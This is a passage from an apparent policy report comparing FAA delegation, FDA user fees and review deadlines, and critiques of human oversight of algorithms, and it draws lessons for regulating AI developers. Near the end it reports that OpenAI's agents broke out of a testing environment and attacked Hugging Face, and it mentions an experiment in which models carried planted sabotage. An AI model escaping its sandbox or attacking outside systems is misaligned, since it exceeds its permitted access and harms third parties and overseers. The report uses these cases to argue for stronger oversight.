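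Congress kept the delegation program, so manufacturers still employ many of the people who check their aircraft. The FAA only has to audit each company's ODA unit once every seven years. The advisers may matter more than the audits, because they can hear about a problem while the company is still designing the plane.

### Faster drug approval, paid for by drug companies

In the United States, drug reviewers work for the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company can't sell a new drug there until the FDA approves it, and for decades critics complained that this took too long. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire reviewers, and in return the agency aimed to finish its reviews by fixed deadlines.

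*Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, gives figures for roughly the first decade. Staff numbers are in full-time equivalents and include reviewers of biologics, such as gene therapies.

| | Early in the program | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for drug and biologic reviews | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| Staff for all other FDA work | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |
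| Share of review spending from fees | 7% (1993) | Nearly 50% (2001) |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |

The number of expert reviewers grew by more than 80% in eight years while reviews got faster. A clause in the act helped protect this growth by letting the FDA collect fees only if it kept spending at least as much of its own budget on reviews as before, adjusted for inflation. This stopped the government from replacing its own funding with the companies' fees. But the FDA had 15% fewer staff for other tasks, such as food safety and inspecting medical device makers, partly because the clause took money from that work and partly because Congress did not fund pay raises.

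Whether the fees caused the faster approvals is disputed. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Harvard found that the program had no impact on approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). Either way, the fees paid for many more reviewers.

When Congress renewed the program in 1997, the FDA agreed to shorter deadlines and new duties, such as meeting with companies during drug development. GAO found that reviewers' workload grew, and that this may have left them less time for training and led more of them to quit. The FDA could meet a deadline by sending the company a list of problems to resolve instead of making a final decision. The share of standard applications that it approved in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001.

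### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

GAO reported that the FDA or the manufacturers had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before the program began and 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after, a small difference. Within the program, the rate rose from 1.56% for drugs approved in 1993–96 to 5.34% for those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to compare four-year periods.

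In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues ran a more direct test by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with other drugs. The FDA could not replicate their numbers, and one of its officials said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted some mistakes but said the FDA's records contained errors too.

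KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives Carpenter's corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so misclassifying a few could change the ratio noticeably. The two sides also seem to have defined "near" differently, since Carpenter put only 28% of the drugs in that group.

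*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later and larger study, first examined the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals since 1950. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals did not peak in the sixth month before the deadline existed.

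They then examined the safety records of 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label. If 5% of other drugs get such a warning, about 15% of these would. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high.

Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. The study reduced this problem by accounting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. It also found similar results when it used a comparison group of drugs approved before the deadlines existed, after reviews of about the same length. The association is strong enough to take seriously, but it does not prove that haste caused the harm. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that hurried reviewers neglected the last steps, such as deciding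 which warnings to put on the label.

The hiring and the deadlines were separate parts of the agreement, and the evidence of harm concerns only the deadlines. Psychiatric Times quotes the 2008 study's argument that more staff and less reliance on deadlines would make reviews just as efficient without the added risk. The program also helped patients who got useful drugs sooner, a benefit the safety figures don't measure.

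The FDA's deadlines limit how long reviewers can take, whereas the EU Code's 20 business days are meant to give testers enough time. Lawmakers who worry that safety reviews will slow AI companies may want to copy the FDA's deadlines. The agency's experience suggests that doing so could cancel some of the benefit of hiring more experts.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Some laws require a person to approve or correct what an algorithm decides. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on this kind of oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, and 14 emphasized that officials could use their discretion. The other seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

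Green concluded that people usually can't do what these policies expect of them. They tend to trust automated advice too much, even after training and clear instructions to check it. When they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Police in London who supervised a facial recognition system thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which led to more detention. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

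Catching an algorithm's mistakes is often harder than the task the algorithm took over, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff do and then ask the same staff to find the errors.

Green also objects that the rules give false assurance. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had said himself that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

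The 737 MAX shows how relying on people to correct a machine can be deadly. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the plane would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the acceptable rate. It decided that Boeing had to change the MCAS software, but until then it relied on pilots to follow a new procedure for counteracting it. A second 737 MAX crashed less than four months later.

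Green wants to keep people involved in the decisions, and would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could test the oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

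Other researchers are less pessimistic. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed and points to research on systems that help people and machines work together. In one design, the system passes a case to a person only when it can't narrow the answer to one option. The paper argues that since lawmakers keep requiring human oversight, researchers should work out when it is effective. Green himself mentions a simple improvement, having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's answer. The two positions overlap in that both would have lawmakers ask for evidence that the oversight works.

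Green's criticism is about people who check an algorithm's individual decisions. It applies to an expert who approves an automated alignment audit after glancing at the average scores, but much less to a biologist who tests a model directly. Even in audits, human checking can work, as it did in Anthropic's sabotage experiment.

That experiment is close to the kind of test Green recommends. Before accepting a developer's reviews as a safeguard, a regulator could give the reviewers several models with planted faults and see how many of the faults they find. The same test would work for an automated reviewer.

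### Payment, employment and the power to refuse

The three review systems differ in ways that help explain their results.

| | Meta | Aviation | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the reviewers | Meta | The manufacturer, for delegated work | Drug companies' fees and the government |
| Who employs them | Meta | The manufacturer, for delegated work | The FDA |
| Who can stop a release | Risk assessors before the change, usually the product team under the 2025 plan | The FAA, which depends partly on what the company's employees report | The FDA |
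| What the duty calls for | A privacy review | FAA approval, partly through company employees it authorizes | FDA approval, usually by a deadline |

Industry funding did not by itself prevent independent review. By 2001, drug companies were paying for about half of the FDA's review work, but they paid the agency and, unlike AI developers under SB 315, could not choose their reviewer. The Michigan and Harvard researchers said their findings refuted claims that the fees might lead the FDA to favor larger companies. Drug companies influenced the FDA mainly through the deadlines they received in return for the fees.

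The reviewers' employer mattered more. Boeing's ODA staff had the skills and legal authority to object, but they worked for a company that needed the plane approved. Government employment doesn't guarantee that an agency will listen to its experts, either. *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (Lurie, 2002) cites a survey by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which FDA physicians said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved over three years.

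A regulator also needs information to use its power to refuse approval. The FAA could have refused to approve the MAX, but it did not understand MCAS well enough to see a reason to. This is an argument for letting outside evaluators see an AI developer's internal findings and talk to its staff without a manager present.

A fee like the FDA's would be affordable for AI developers. The earlier estimate for the EU Code came to about 17 full-time testing teams for ten developers. If each team had 30 people who worked 240 eight-hour days a year at $400 an hour, the total would be

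$$17 \times 30 \times 240 \times 8 \times \$400 \approx \$392\text{ million}.$$

Each developer would pay about $39 million a year. On the earlier assumptions, Anthropic would lose the same amount if one major model were delayed by just over four days. The 510 testers would equal about half the staff the FDA added between 1992 and 2000. Finding the testers would be harder than paying for them, and the FDA's trouble with turnover suggests that keeping them would be difficult too.

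### Why AI is harder to regulate this way

A standard FDA drug review takes about ten months when it goes well. Anthropic would release about 11 models in that time at its 2026 pace. A regulator could review only the most important models, but it would then need an exemption for similar ones, like the one in the EU Code. The FAA did much the same with the 737, approving a dozen amended versions over five decades without ever requiring a completely new certification, even for the MAX.

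Aviation and medicine also have better measures of safety than AI does. The FAA has a limit of one death per 10 million flight hours, and it could estimate from the first crash that the MAX was far above that limit. Drug companies test their products on patients before they apply for approval. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, so AI experts have to decide both what to test and whether the result is acceptable.

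Approval before sale can also come too late for AI, because an AI system can do harm during testing. An airliner can't crash while it is still being designed, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after breaking out of a testing environment. A rule that covers only public releases would not cover an accident like that. Recalls also work less well for AI. The FAA could ground the MAX in the United States, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't take back the copies.

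Another difference is that the FDA in the 1990s could not buy computation that did a reviewer's job, so paying for more reviews meant hiring more people. By 2025, Meta could automate reviews instead, and AI developers have even better options for automation. Unless a law required otherwise, an agency that collected fees from AI developers could spend most of the money on automated tests.
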